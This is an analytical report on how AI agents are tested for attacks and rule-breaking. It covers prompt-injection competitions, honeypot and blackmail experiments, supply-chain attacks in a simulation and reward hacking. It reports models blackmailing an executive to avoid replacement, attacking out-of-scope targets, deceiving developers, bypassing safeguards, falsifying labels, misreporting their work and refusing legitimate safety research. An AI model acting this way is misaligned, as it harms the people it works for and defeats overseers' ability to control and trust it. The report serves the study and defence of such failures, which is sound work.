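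The other measurements suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. A larger share of the AI group also completed each of 21 of the 22 steps in the work. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome, which they had registered in advance.

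The models were good at step-by-step instructions but often wrong on a task that required analysing genetic sequences, and beginners may not have known enough to notice the errors. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models more did not do better in the one task where the researchers could check this.

The trial is more than a year old, and participants worked mostly with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available only in the last few weeks. Today's models may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, and people have had another year to learn how to use them. The trial was easier than real life in one respect, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials. The result is a loose baseline for mid-2025 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it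 as an estimate of the worst case.

### Users who attack the agent

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports on a month-long public competition with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents running on 22 leading models, without knowing which model they faced. The agents worked in 44 invented deployments with simulated tools, and each deployment had rules, such as keeping one patient's medical records from another. An attack succeeded if the agent leaked confidential information, adopted a forbidden objective, produced forbidden content or took a forbidden action. AI systems judged the attacks first, and human experts ruled on appeals.

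The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. When they attacked as the agent's user, by typing into the chat, they succeeded in 5.7% of sessions. That average is a poor guide to what a persistent group can do, because participants using chat and other routes eventually got every model to commit every kind of violation in the competition.

Persistence also helps attackers within a single conversation. According to VentureBeat, the testing company Promptfoo jailbroke OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 4.3% of attempts at baseline, but in 78.5% of attempts in scenarios with several exchanges. A company that tests its payments agent only with single messages from employees could therefore badly underestimate what a patient employee could get it to do.

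In a law firm's 2026 assessment of a consumer assistant, published on Mondaq, testers used only the chat window that any customer has. They gained full control of the computing environment in which the agent ran, removed its safety instructions and turned it into a tool for attacking the product's other users. The agent did most of this for them, because it was configured to be resourceful and act autonomously, and it looked for a way around any barrier that stopped it. The limits on its behaviour were mainly written instructions that it could change, and little outside the agent enforced them. The testers had the agent plan further attacks but did not carry them out.

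This single case proves that the weakness existed, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from it because the firm does not say how many products withstood the same testing. The firm also sells such assessments and does not name the product. The consequences were severe because of the agent's permissions. If the same conversation had persuaded a chatbot with no tools, the testers would have obtained only unwelcome text.

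### Outsiders who take over the agent

Agents can be hijacked because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one input. A payments agent that reads an invoice has no fully reliable way to tell the company's orders from sentences that a supplier wrote. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an early attempt to measure the problem. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the tests in January 2025, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute.

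Its staff used AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich with simulated office, travel, messaging and banking environments. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the hostile task hidden in its data. The agents ran on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to these attacks.

The strongest attack already in the framework succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then had a red team develop new attacks for this model. The team developed them on some of the user tasks in the office environment and tested them on others it had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. It also worked in the other three environments, though it was not designed for them. The model had resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor, so a buyer who looked only at those results would have overestimated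 its security.

CAISI also examined five hostile tasks separately, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting the user's files. The average success rate was 57% for one attempt and 80% after 25 attempts at each task. If every task had a 57% chance of success on each independent try, at least one of 25 tries would almost always succeed. The smaller rise means that some tasks were much harder to trigger than others. The average is therefore a poor measure of risk, since an agent that often sends harmless emails and seldom gives away files could score the same as one that does the opposite.

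The competition that Zou and colleagues describe also included hijacking. Attacks through material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, nearly five times the rate for attacks by the agent's own user. For forbidden actions, the category closest to a wrongful payment, the rates were 36.8% for hijacking and 4.2% for attacks by the user. The two kinds of attack did not always involve the same scenarios, so part of the gap may come from the choice of tasks. Still, a company that had tested one of these agents only with dishonest employees would have missed the kind of attack that succeeded more often.

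A newer competition dealt only with hijacking. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. The agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. An attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer to the user showed no sign of it. The second condition is realistic because few users read the full record of what an agent did.

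In all, 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Opus 4.5 in 13. The organisers hid the models' names and most models faced a similar number of attackers, so these differences probably reflect the models themselves. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were tested, helped write the paper, as did staff of CAISI and UK AISI.

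Counting an attack as successful only if the agent conceals it makes the safest models look even safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those cases. Opus 4.5 concealed about 24% of its harmful actions, which suggests that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its published rate. The company that lost €18,400 would count the payment as a failure even if the agent mentioned it afterwards.

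Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single-turn attack, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Few real attackers know that much. But the rates are averages over all attempts, including beginners' attempts and failed experiments, so a skilled attacker could exceed them. When the researchers reran attacks that had worked once against the Claude and GPT models, the attacks succeeded at least half the time. An attacker who has found a working attack on Opus 4.5 can therefore expect a success rate a hundred times the published average.

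Attacks also carry over from one model to another. The researchers collected 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Resisting a library of attacks that worked on weak models is therefore poor evidence that a model is secure, and a criminal who finds an attack that works on the most resistant model can probably use it on many others.

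### Who decides whether an attack succeeded

Large tests produce more transcripts than people can read, so testers often have another AI model judge them. Government institutes from nine jurisdictions, including Singapore, Japan, France, Kenya and the UK, examined how well this works. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the results in *International Joint Testing Exercise* and treat the lessons about method as more important than the scores.

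One part of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, some contained a hostile instruction in the data, and some were innocent but easy to handle unsafely, such as posting a file of messages that included a password. Two other models judged each run, and human annotators then made their own assessment.

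The first judge disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the second in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to his own, and the judges classed the request as harmless. In other runs, the agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. Humans counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some judges passed it. One judge noted that the agent had started the task but still classed the response as an outright refusal.

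Errors of this size matter most when the true rate is low. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless runs as harmful and makes no other mistakes, an attack success rate of 0.2% appears as about 2.2%. If the judge instead misses a third of the harmful runs, a true rate of 3% appears as 2%. Human labels are not perfectly reliable either, since the annotators disagreed about borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send a doctor personal data without removing the patient's name.

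The organisers of the 2026 competition reduced the problem by using a program in most scenarios to check whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI judge only to assess the wording of its answer. A company can check its payments agent the same way, since a program can tell from the payment record whether money left without a real approval. The company will need human readers more for questions such as whether the agent misled an employee.

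The safety scores in the joint exercise are easy to misread. One agent passed 46% of tasks on average and the other 23%, but the failures included refusals of innocent requests as well as harmful acts. In some tasks, an agent also failed if it could not work the tools, which happened in about 30% of the innocent tasks in English. Some passes were the result of badly designed tests. When the designers hid a hostile instruction in a web page or a profile, the agent sometimes copied it as ordinary text without treating it as an instruction, so the test did not measure its resistance.

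Unrealistic tools also caused problems. Agents kept using standard code-search commands that the simulated tool, unlike the real one, did not accept. In the English tasks alone, the annotators found at least seven runs in which an agent appeared to realise that it was in a simulation. One of these agents created a false identity and added a warning about using such simulations responsibly. That run does not show whether the agent would have refused a real request.

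The fraud and leakage results come from a single run of each task. Another part of the exercise, on hacking skills, gives an idea of how much results can vary between runs. Two models tried each task ten times. On the easier of two sets of tasks, they solved 49% and 57% of the tasks in some attempts but not in others, so a single run of any of those tasks could have shown either success or failure. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and changed little after that.

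The testers also varied the agents' settings, but the choice of exercises affected the success rate more than any setting did. One model reached its token limit, the maximum amount of text it may process, on 81% of the harder tasks it failed. Doubling the limit hardly helped, because the model was using its tokens on approaches that did not work. Without this extra trial, the testers could easily have blamed the limit for the failures. A higher limit may still help newer models that make better use of a long run.

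### Why the rates cannot be ranked side by side

Claude Opus 4.5 took part in several of these tests, and its results range from 0% to 63%.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | What the testers counted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition, Dziemian and colleagues | About 12,000 attempts by people of varying skill; the agent had to act and conceal it | 0.5% |
| Rerun of collected attacks, Dziemian and colleagues | 2,679 attacks that had each beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
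| Benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, one attempt | A single strong attack | 4.7% |
| The same benchmark, 100 attempts | At least one success in 100 tries | 63% |
| Computer-use test with extended reasoning | Attacks on an agent that operates a computer | 0% |

The benchmark results come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and the computer-use result from VentureBeat. The figures don't contradict each other, because the testers used different attacks, definitions of success and numbers of attempts. The model's settings also affect the results. In the public competition, Opus 4.5 ran without extended reasoning, and attackers succeeded in 1.1% of attempts when it operated a computer, compared with 0% in the last row.

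Press coverage can also mislabel figures. The Decoder presents the 4.7% and 63% as results of a general benchmark, while VentureBeat attributes them to coding environments. Anthropic lists its tool-use benchmark and its tests with adaptive attackers under separate headings in the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests. A deployer who wants to rely on a number should check the original table.

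No formula can convert the success rate for a single attempt into the rate for many attempts. If each attack on the Gray Swan benchmark had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and 99% in 100. The reported figures for Opus 4.5 are 33.6% and 63%, evidently because the model was easy to attack in some scenarios and resisted attacks in others. If one developer publishes the rate for a single attempt and another the rate for 100, their customers cannot put the two on a common scale.

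Attack success rates can show a false trend when their denominators differ. Zou and colleagues reported an overall success rate of 12.7% per session in the 2025 competition, and the 2026 competition had a rate of 3.2% per attempt. Dividing both competitions' successes by attempts gives 3.4% and 3.2%, so the apparent fourfold drop almost disappears. In 2026, participants could also try an attack several times before submitting it for judgement, and 12.8% of submissions succeeded, almost exactly the 2025 per-session rate. None of these pairs is a fair comparison, since the models, the scenarios and the definition of success all changed.

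CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such competitions for comparing models, which is a sound use of them. A company choosing between two models can learn something from their results in the same competition, because both faced the same tasks and rules. But it should not use either model's attack success rate to predict how often attacks would succeed in its own accounts office.

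### Whether newer models are harder to attack

The best evidence that they are comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. The card compares models on the same benchmark, which avoids most of the problems above. According to TechFeed, the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan, UK AISI and CAISI. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models already scored almost perfectly.

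Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the main results. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, they succeeded in 16.5% of cases within 15 attempts.

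Google's models improved in the same way. Dziemian and colleagues tried their collected attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, and 16% succeeded, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older model because people had developed some of the attacks against it.

But newer models are not always more secure. On the Opus 5 benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an attack success rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts, close to GPT-5.5's 20.8%, and the other versions of GPT-5.6 did worse than Sol. Among the 13 models in the 2026 competition, those with better scores on a difficult science test had slightly lower attack success rates, but the link was weak enough to be chance. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on the model family and how its developer trained it than on general ability. OpenAI describes its latest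 flagship, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long tasks. This claim is about malicious users, so it doesn't show how well Astra resists hostile emails.

CAISI's experiment is the main reason for caution about the Opus 5 figures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also looked like a clear improvement until a red team wrote attacks specifically for it. Opus 5 may resist such tailored attacks much better, but a benchmark with a fixed list of attacks cannot show whether it does. Developers also receive the competition data on their own models to help them improve resistance. This is a good use of the data, but it may make later models better at resisting known kinds of attack than new ones.

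Anthropic reports a still stronger result for agents that use a web browser. Attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios are independent trials, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 2.3% on the attack success rate. Anthropic ran the tests in its own software, so a company that connects the model to a different browser or mailbox cannot assume the same rate. The Decoder contrasts the result with OpenAI's December 2025 statement that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

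The claim is therefore well supported for some families of models and for known kinds of attack. For the payments agent, the improvement is worth having. At the benchmark rates, a criminal who sent 15 hostile emails to each of 1,000 companies could expect to succeed at about 200 of them if they all used GPT-5.6 Sol, and at about 20 if they all used Opus 5. At €18,400 per payment, the total loss would fall from €3.68 million to €368,000, which would still be a good return for the criminal.

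## Experiments on agents that break their operators' rules

A payments agent that resists every hostile email may still fill in the approval field itself when the approver is on holiday. To test for this, experimenters have to set up a similar situation. They give the agent a task and a limit, add some pressure or temptation to cross the limit, and leave a way to cross it within reach without telling the agent to use it.

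That last condition is hard to meet. If the operator tells the agent to clear the overdue invoices "whatever it takes", a reader of the results can object that the agent only did as it was told. If the operator never states the limit, the agent may have had fair reason to think its action was allowed. Many disputes about these experiments concern how clearly the operator stated the limit and how strongly the scenario pushed the agent to break it.

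AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* says that finding out whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity is a much harder scientific problem than testing its capabilities. How often a model misbehaves can change with the deadline, the wording of the rule or the size of the obstacle, so each measured rate applies only to the scenario tested.

### One scenario from start to score

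OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built this way. It uses the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which a model must break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, to prove that it got in. Some of these problems may be impossible. As a trap, or honeypot, OpenAI planted a second flag in a separate service that looks like part of the surrounding infrastructure. Breaking into that service takes about as much work as solving one of the easier ExploitGym problems, so an agent can't do it by accident.

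The agent starts on its assigned target and usually fails. It can then keep trying, give up or turn to the honeypot. The task does not authorise an attack on that service, and OpenAI expects a well-behaved model to leave it alone however often its legitimate attempts fail. An agent fails the test if it mounts a substantial attack on the honeypot. A separate AI model also reads the agent's written reasoning to check whether an agent that behaved well did so because it recognised the trap.

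At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. Both models ran without the cyber safeguards in customers' versions. OpenAI had also chosen the problems to be as frustrating as possible, so the 55.4% rate would badly overstate how often Sol misbehaves in ordinary work.

### Blackmail in an invented company

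The best-known experiment of this kind is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company, along with a harmless business goal. In one scenario, the agent reads emails showing that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Nobody suggests that the agent use the affair against him. The researchers counted how often it threatened to expose him unless he dropped the plan.

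Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. All five models are more than a year old. DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a law firm's account of the study, reports that every model misbehaved in at least one scenario. In the most extreme scenario, some let a fictional executive die. The models' written reasoning often described the act as unethical and then justified it by the stakes, so these were not mistakes like misreading an account number.

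Lynch and colleagues varied whether the company's new direction conflicted with the agent's assigned goal and whether the agent was threatened with replacement. According to DLA Piper, either pressure was enough to produce harmful actions, and the models behaved ethically when the researchers removed both. This comparison links the behaviour to the pressure and rules out a general readiness to blackmail anyone whose secrets the models find in emails.

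The researchers also had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. This difference is worrying for anyone who relies on tests. However, the researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote, so the result is a correlation, and some other difference between the runs could have affected both what the model stated and whether it blackmailed the executive.

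### An attack nobody requested

UK AISI published a newer simulation on 28 September 2026. It gave models a difficult cybersecurity test in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. The institute based the scenario on real cases in which AI models had attacked open-source software projects during tests. Other AI models simulated every tool and website, so the agent could not reach any real systems. The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers switched off.

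The experiment measured supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that others will install. Astra completed one against an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In the process, Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews.

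OpenAI had already reported a lower figure for this evaluation in early September: 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments then, so the difference may come from a revised scenario or a different way of counting. It would therefore be a mistake to quote either figure as a correction of the other.

Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even in runs where it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The reply didn't mention an attack, so only a generous reading would make it an authorisation. A company should still be careful about what its systems send automatically when the approver is away. A payments agent, for example, could take an out-of-office reply as approval.

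The result also depends on the model's skill, because the rate of completed attacks excludes failed attempts to plant harmful code. A more capable model can therefore have a higher rate without being more inclined to attack. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference between Astra and the older models, since UK AISI found that Astra also carried out a range of unsanctioned attack activities more often.

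### Competing explanations

To find out why agents cross limits, an experimenter has to change one feature of a scenario at a time. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied 12 features of the environment in this way. Six were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a system protecting its own aims, and six were not. According to UK AISI's account of the work, the strategic features included a conflict with the operators, a threat to the model's continued operation and whether anyone was monitoring the model. The non-strategic features included the date on which the scenario is set and an explicit instruction not to misbehave.

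They estimated the effects with generalised linear models. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual version is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where p is the probability that the agent crosses the limit, each x is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and each b is the size of that feature's effect. Suppose a payments agent forges an approval in 5% of runs when the approver is at his desk, and the effect of his absence is 1.5. The odds then rise by a factor of about 4.5, and the forgery rate goes from 5% to about 19%. If changing the date in the scenario had an effect just as large, the experimenters would have little reason to think that the agent was reasoning about the approver at all.

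Järviniemi and colleagues also guarded against circular analysis, which means using the same data to form a hypothesis and to test it. The temptation to do this is strong in this field. If a researcher rewrites a scenario until the model misbehaves and then reports the rate from those same runs, that rate partly reflects how long the researcher kept rewriting.

Testers most often attribute rule-breaking to the agent's persistence. SecurityBrief UK reports that UK AISI attributed an incident in its own testing to an agent persistently pursuing its assigned objective. OpenAI blames most misbehaviour in coding on eagerness to finish the task, combined with an assumption that anything not prohibited is allowed. One of OpenAI's tests checks whether an agent respects a barrier it has just met, such as an error denying it access. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and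 Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, and the test has no version without a barrier for comparison. To isolate the effect of persistence, experimenters would have to vary how often the agent has already failed or how strongly its instructions emphasise finishing.

A related explanation is that training can reward cheating. Developers reward models for passing automatic tests, and a model that passes without doing the work receives the same reward. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in UK AISI's cyber evaluations tried to cheat at least some of the time, by taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the task's goal. This is consistent with the training explanation, but also with several others. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tests the cause more directly.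 The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat and then trained it on programming tasks where cheating was rewarded. It learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, including attempts at sabotage. When the training prompts told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated but misbehaved much less in other ways.

The clearest experimental results concern unclear instructions. In the evaluation that OpenAI reported, UK AISI reworded the instructions to rule out the internet more explicitly, and Astra's attacks fell from 60 runs in 499 to 2 in 500, a drop too large to be due to chance. In a subset of runs chosen because they were likely to go wrong, Astra considered scope in its reasoning every time. It had therefore noticed the limit and often resolved the doubt in its own favour, and the clearer wording left less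 doubt to resolve. The remaining rate of 0.4% (95% interval about 0.05% to 1.4%) is too high for a company to rely on wording alone.

OpenAI made a similar comparison in its workplace tests. Agents worked in email, sales and other office software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, but every task could be completed safely. Without further guidance, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests. When its instructions included a policy on which actions need the user's approval, the rate fell to 7.4%. Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. With the policy, two smaller and older models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, had rates of 4.6% and 5.3%, almost level with Astra. A deployer might gain as much by adding an approval policy as by buying the newer model. The policy did not reduce Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it.

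These workplace failures probably include both circumvention and misunderstanding. Sol circumvented a restriction in only 0.4% of tests, so many of its unauthorised transactions may have been misunderstandings, which count as accidents in the earlier table. Clear instructions help most with failures of that kind.

The role of impossible tasks is harder to judge. The honeypot test uses problems that the models can hardly ever solve, and the blackmail study closed off the ethical routes to the agent's goal. Both found high rates of misbehaviour. But Sol also failed often in the workplace tests, where a safe route always existed, so an impossible task isn't necessary for misbehaviour. An experimenter could measure how much impossibility contributes by planting the same honeypot beside problems of varying difficulty. If attacks rose steadily as the problems got harder, deployers would know to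 give agents an acceptable way to report that they are stuck.

The last explanation is role-play. Language models are trained on many stories in which a threatened machine turns on its makers, and the model may be continuing one. Or it may have worked out that the targets are fake and see no harm in attacking them. Astra often considered in its reasoning that UK AISI's environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the result would be much weaker evidence about how it behaves in real work, as OpenAI acknowledges in its card. In the blackmail study, however, Claude Opus 4 misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real, which is evidence against the simple version of this explanation. An agent that behaves badly only in simulations is also dangerous if it can mistake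 a real system for a simulated one. In four incidents Anthropic investigated, the operators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access when it was connected to the open internet.

### Whether better training holds up in new scenarios

OpenAI changed Astra's training at several stages, including the mixture of pre-training data and the grading during reinforcement learning, which penalised cheating and unauthorised actions. It trained the model on examples of how its principles apply in practice. OpenAI built two of the tests after training had finished, so Astra cannot have been trained on them. Most of the results favour Astra.

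| Test | What counts as failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked command (built after training) | Retrying or bypassing a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Warnings (built after training) | Seeking a way around a barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Honeypot | Substantial attack on the planted service | 55.4% | 0% |
| Workplace tasks, no approval policy | Any of seven kinds of harmful outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |
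| Workplace tasks, with approval policy | The same | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Replayed coding tasks | A flag for serious misbehaviour | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Apollo Research, data labelling | Falsifying labels | 36% | 0.17% |
| UK AISI simulation | Completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The last row reverses the order. Both the honeypot test and UK AISI's simulation set an agent a cyber task that it can hardly solve and leave an unauthorised target within reach. Astra never touched the target in the honeypot test but attacked it far more often than Sol in UK AISI's simulation. The obvious difference is that OpenAI planted the target inside the test's own surroundings, while UK AISI put it on a simulated internet. Training that penalises cheating on a test's infrastructure could easily carry over to new test infrastructure but not to a stranger's software project. This could happen even though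 OpenAI, as it states, did not build training exercises to match the honeypot.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws a harsher conclusion. It notes that the improvement is total in the honeypot test but only two- to threefold in realistic work, and argues that OpenAI has been fixing individual failures without fixing the underlying problem. The post calls this pattern difficult to explain any other way, but selection is another possible explanation. OpenAI designed the honeypot test after an incident involving its earlier models and filled it with the problems most likely to tempt a model to cheat. A scenario chosen because old models failed in it tends to overstate the next model's improvement, even if training has improved that model evenly. The post also treats minor flags on the replayed coding tasks as almost equally common for both models,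 whereas OpenAI's card reports them in 19.46% of tasks for Sol and 13.62% for Astra.

The replayed coding tasks are the best evidence of a general improvement, since OpenAI drew all 54,218 from its employees' past work and did not design them as traps. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. If the flags are independent, the true reduction is probably between 30% and 69%. In one of Astra's flagged runs, the user had asked it to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra rewrote the deployment script to make an exception. This closely resembles the agent that fills in its own approval field. The improvement was uneven even on these tasks, since Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

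Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, also found that Astra did much better than Sol. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained the harm false labels would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. Apollo considers Astra's low rates weak evidence because it had only three days for testing and Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it was probably being evaluated.

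*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. It confirmed no sabotage, though two Claude models frequently refused to take part in the work. UK AISI later ran a similar test on Astra and found no sabotage and very few refusals. Together with the supply-chain results, these findings suggest that the models more readily break rules to finish a task than to obstruct one, although the institute tested only a narrow range of behaviour.

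### Are the scenarios too contrived?

The mailbox in the blackmail study contains a motive, a secret and a deadline, and little else that would help the agent keep its job. Real mailboxes rarely contain this combination. Critics reasonably object that a model placed in such a plot will follow it, and that a rate of 96% doesn't measure how often agents blackmail people in practice. Researchers usually reply that the experiments show what a model may do, not how often it will. That limited claim is sound, because a single run in which an agent forges an approval is enough to show that it can.

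But people then use the rates as if they were frequencies. The frequency in use is the product of two numbers:

P(violation) = P(situation) × P(violation given the situation)

An experiment can estimate how often an agent breaks a rule in a given situation, but the company has to use its own records to estimate how often that situation arises. Suppose one payment in 20,000 reaches the agent when the approver is away, the deadline is close and the approval field is open. That is 50 in a million payments. If the agent then looks for a way round the approval rule as often as Astra did in OpenAI's test of warnings (19%), the company can expect between nine and ten forged approvals, worth about €175,000 at €18,400 each. With Sol's rate of 64%, it can expect 32, worth about €589,000. The calculation leaves out any other situation that might lead the agent to break the rule.

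Even the claim that such behavior is possible holds only if the agent acted for reasons that would also apply in real work. If a model blackmails a character because it believes the scenario is fiction, the result doesn't show that it would blackmail a real person. UK AISI partly answers this objection by rebuilding real incidents, since agents had already done something similar outside a simulation. The institute acknowledges that tests built from past incidents find failures that resemble those incidents, and nobody yet has a reliable way to find new kinds.

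Testing agents on realistic, everyday tasks also has limits. *GPT-6 Astra*, another commentary on LessWrong, objects to broad claims about alignment that rest on counts of flags in everyday tasks, and it criticises Anthropic for the same practice. An agent may handle 50,000 ordinary jobs well because it had little to gain by cheating on any of them. Everyday tasks are useful for estimating how often problems arise in similar work, while contrived tasks show how the agent behaves in situations that everyday samples almost never contain. A deployer needs both, and the contrived tasks will be more useful if they include the deployer's own approval rules and deadlines.

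### A release that the results stopped

On 28 September 2026, the day UK AISI published its simulation, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and did not always report accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and for how it reported its work.

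Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had also become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying in scope. This gives some support to the idea that persistence contributed to the regression, since both changes appeared in the same model, but OpenAI had not yet investigated the cause.

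The decision shows that a developer will give up a release over results of this kind, even at a commercially awkward time: the announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. How bad the results must be is much less clear. The model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original Wall Street Journal report did not identify the evaluations. Without the tests, the rates or the threshold, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI's standard was strict or the model did very badly.

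OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, and its system card reported the 60 attacks that UK AISI had found in 499 runs. OpenAI relied on the model's better results elsewhere, and on safeguards and monitoring that the simulation had left out. A decline from the previous model therefore stopped a release, although an alarming attack rate in one scenario had not. Comparing each model with its predecessor is practical because both can face the same tests, but it allows a developer to release a model with a serious weakness as long as the previous one was worse.

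OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report, the model solved UK AISI's most advanced cyber test in little over five hours, when the institute had expected the test to last for months. This result shows the model's skill but not whether OpenAI has repaired the fault that stopped GPT-6.1, which a company would need to know before giving the new model access to its payment system.

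## When the system under test distorts the result

A test score is good evidence about an agent only if the agent earned it by doing the task and would behave the same way in real work. Either condition can fail without an attacker. Suppose the company scores its payments agent on how many overdue invoices it clears from a list. The agent could mark the difficult invoices as "disputed", which takes them off the list without paying anyone. Or it could work out from the test suppliers' oddly similar addresses that it is being tested, and request every required approval only until the test is over.

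### Three estimates of one model's ability

METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, ran into the problem of shortcuts when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Agents usually succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to half. METR measures task length by the time a person would need, not the time the agent runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

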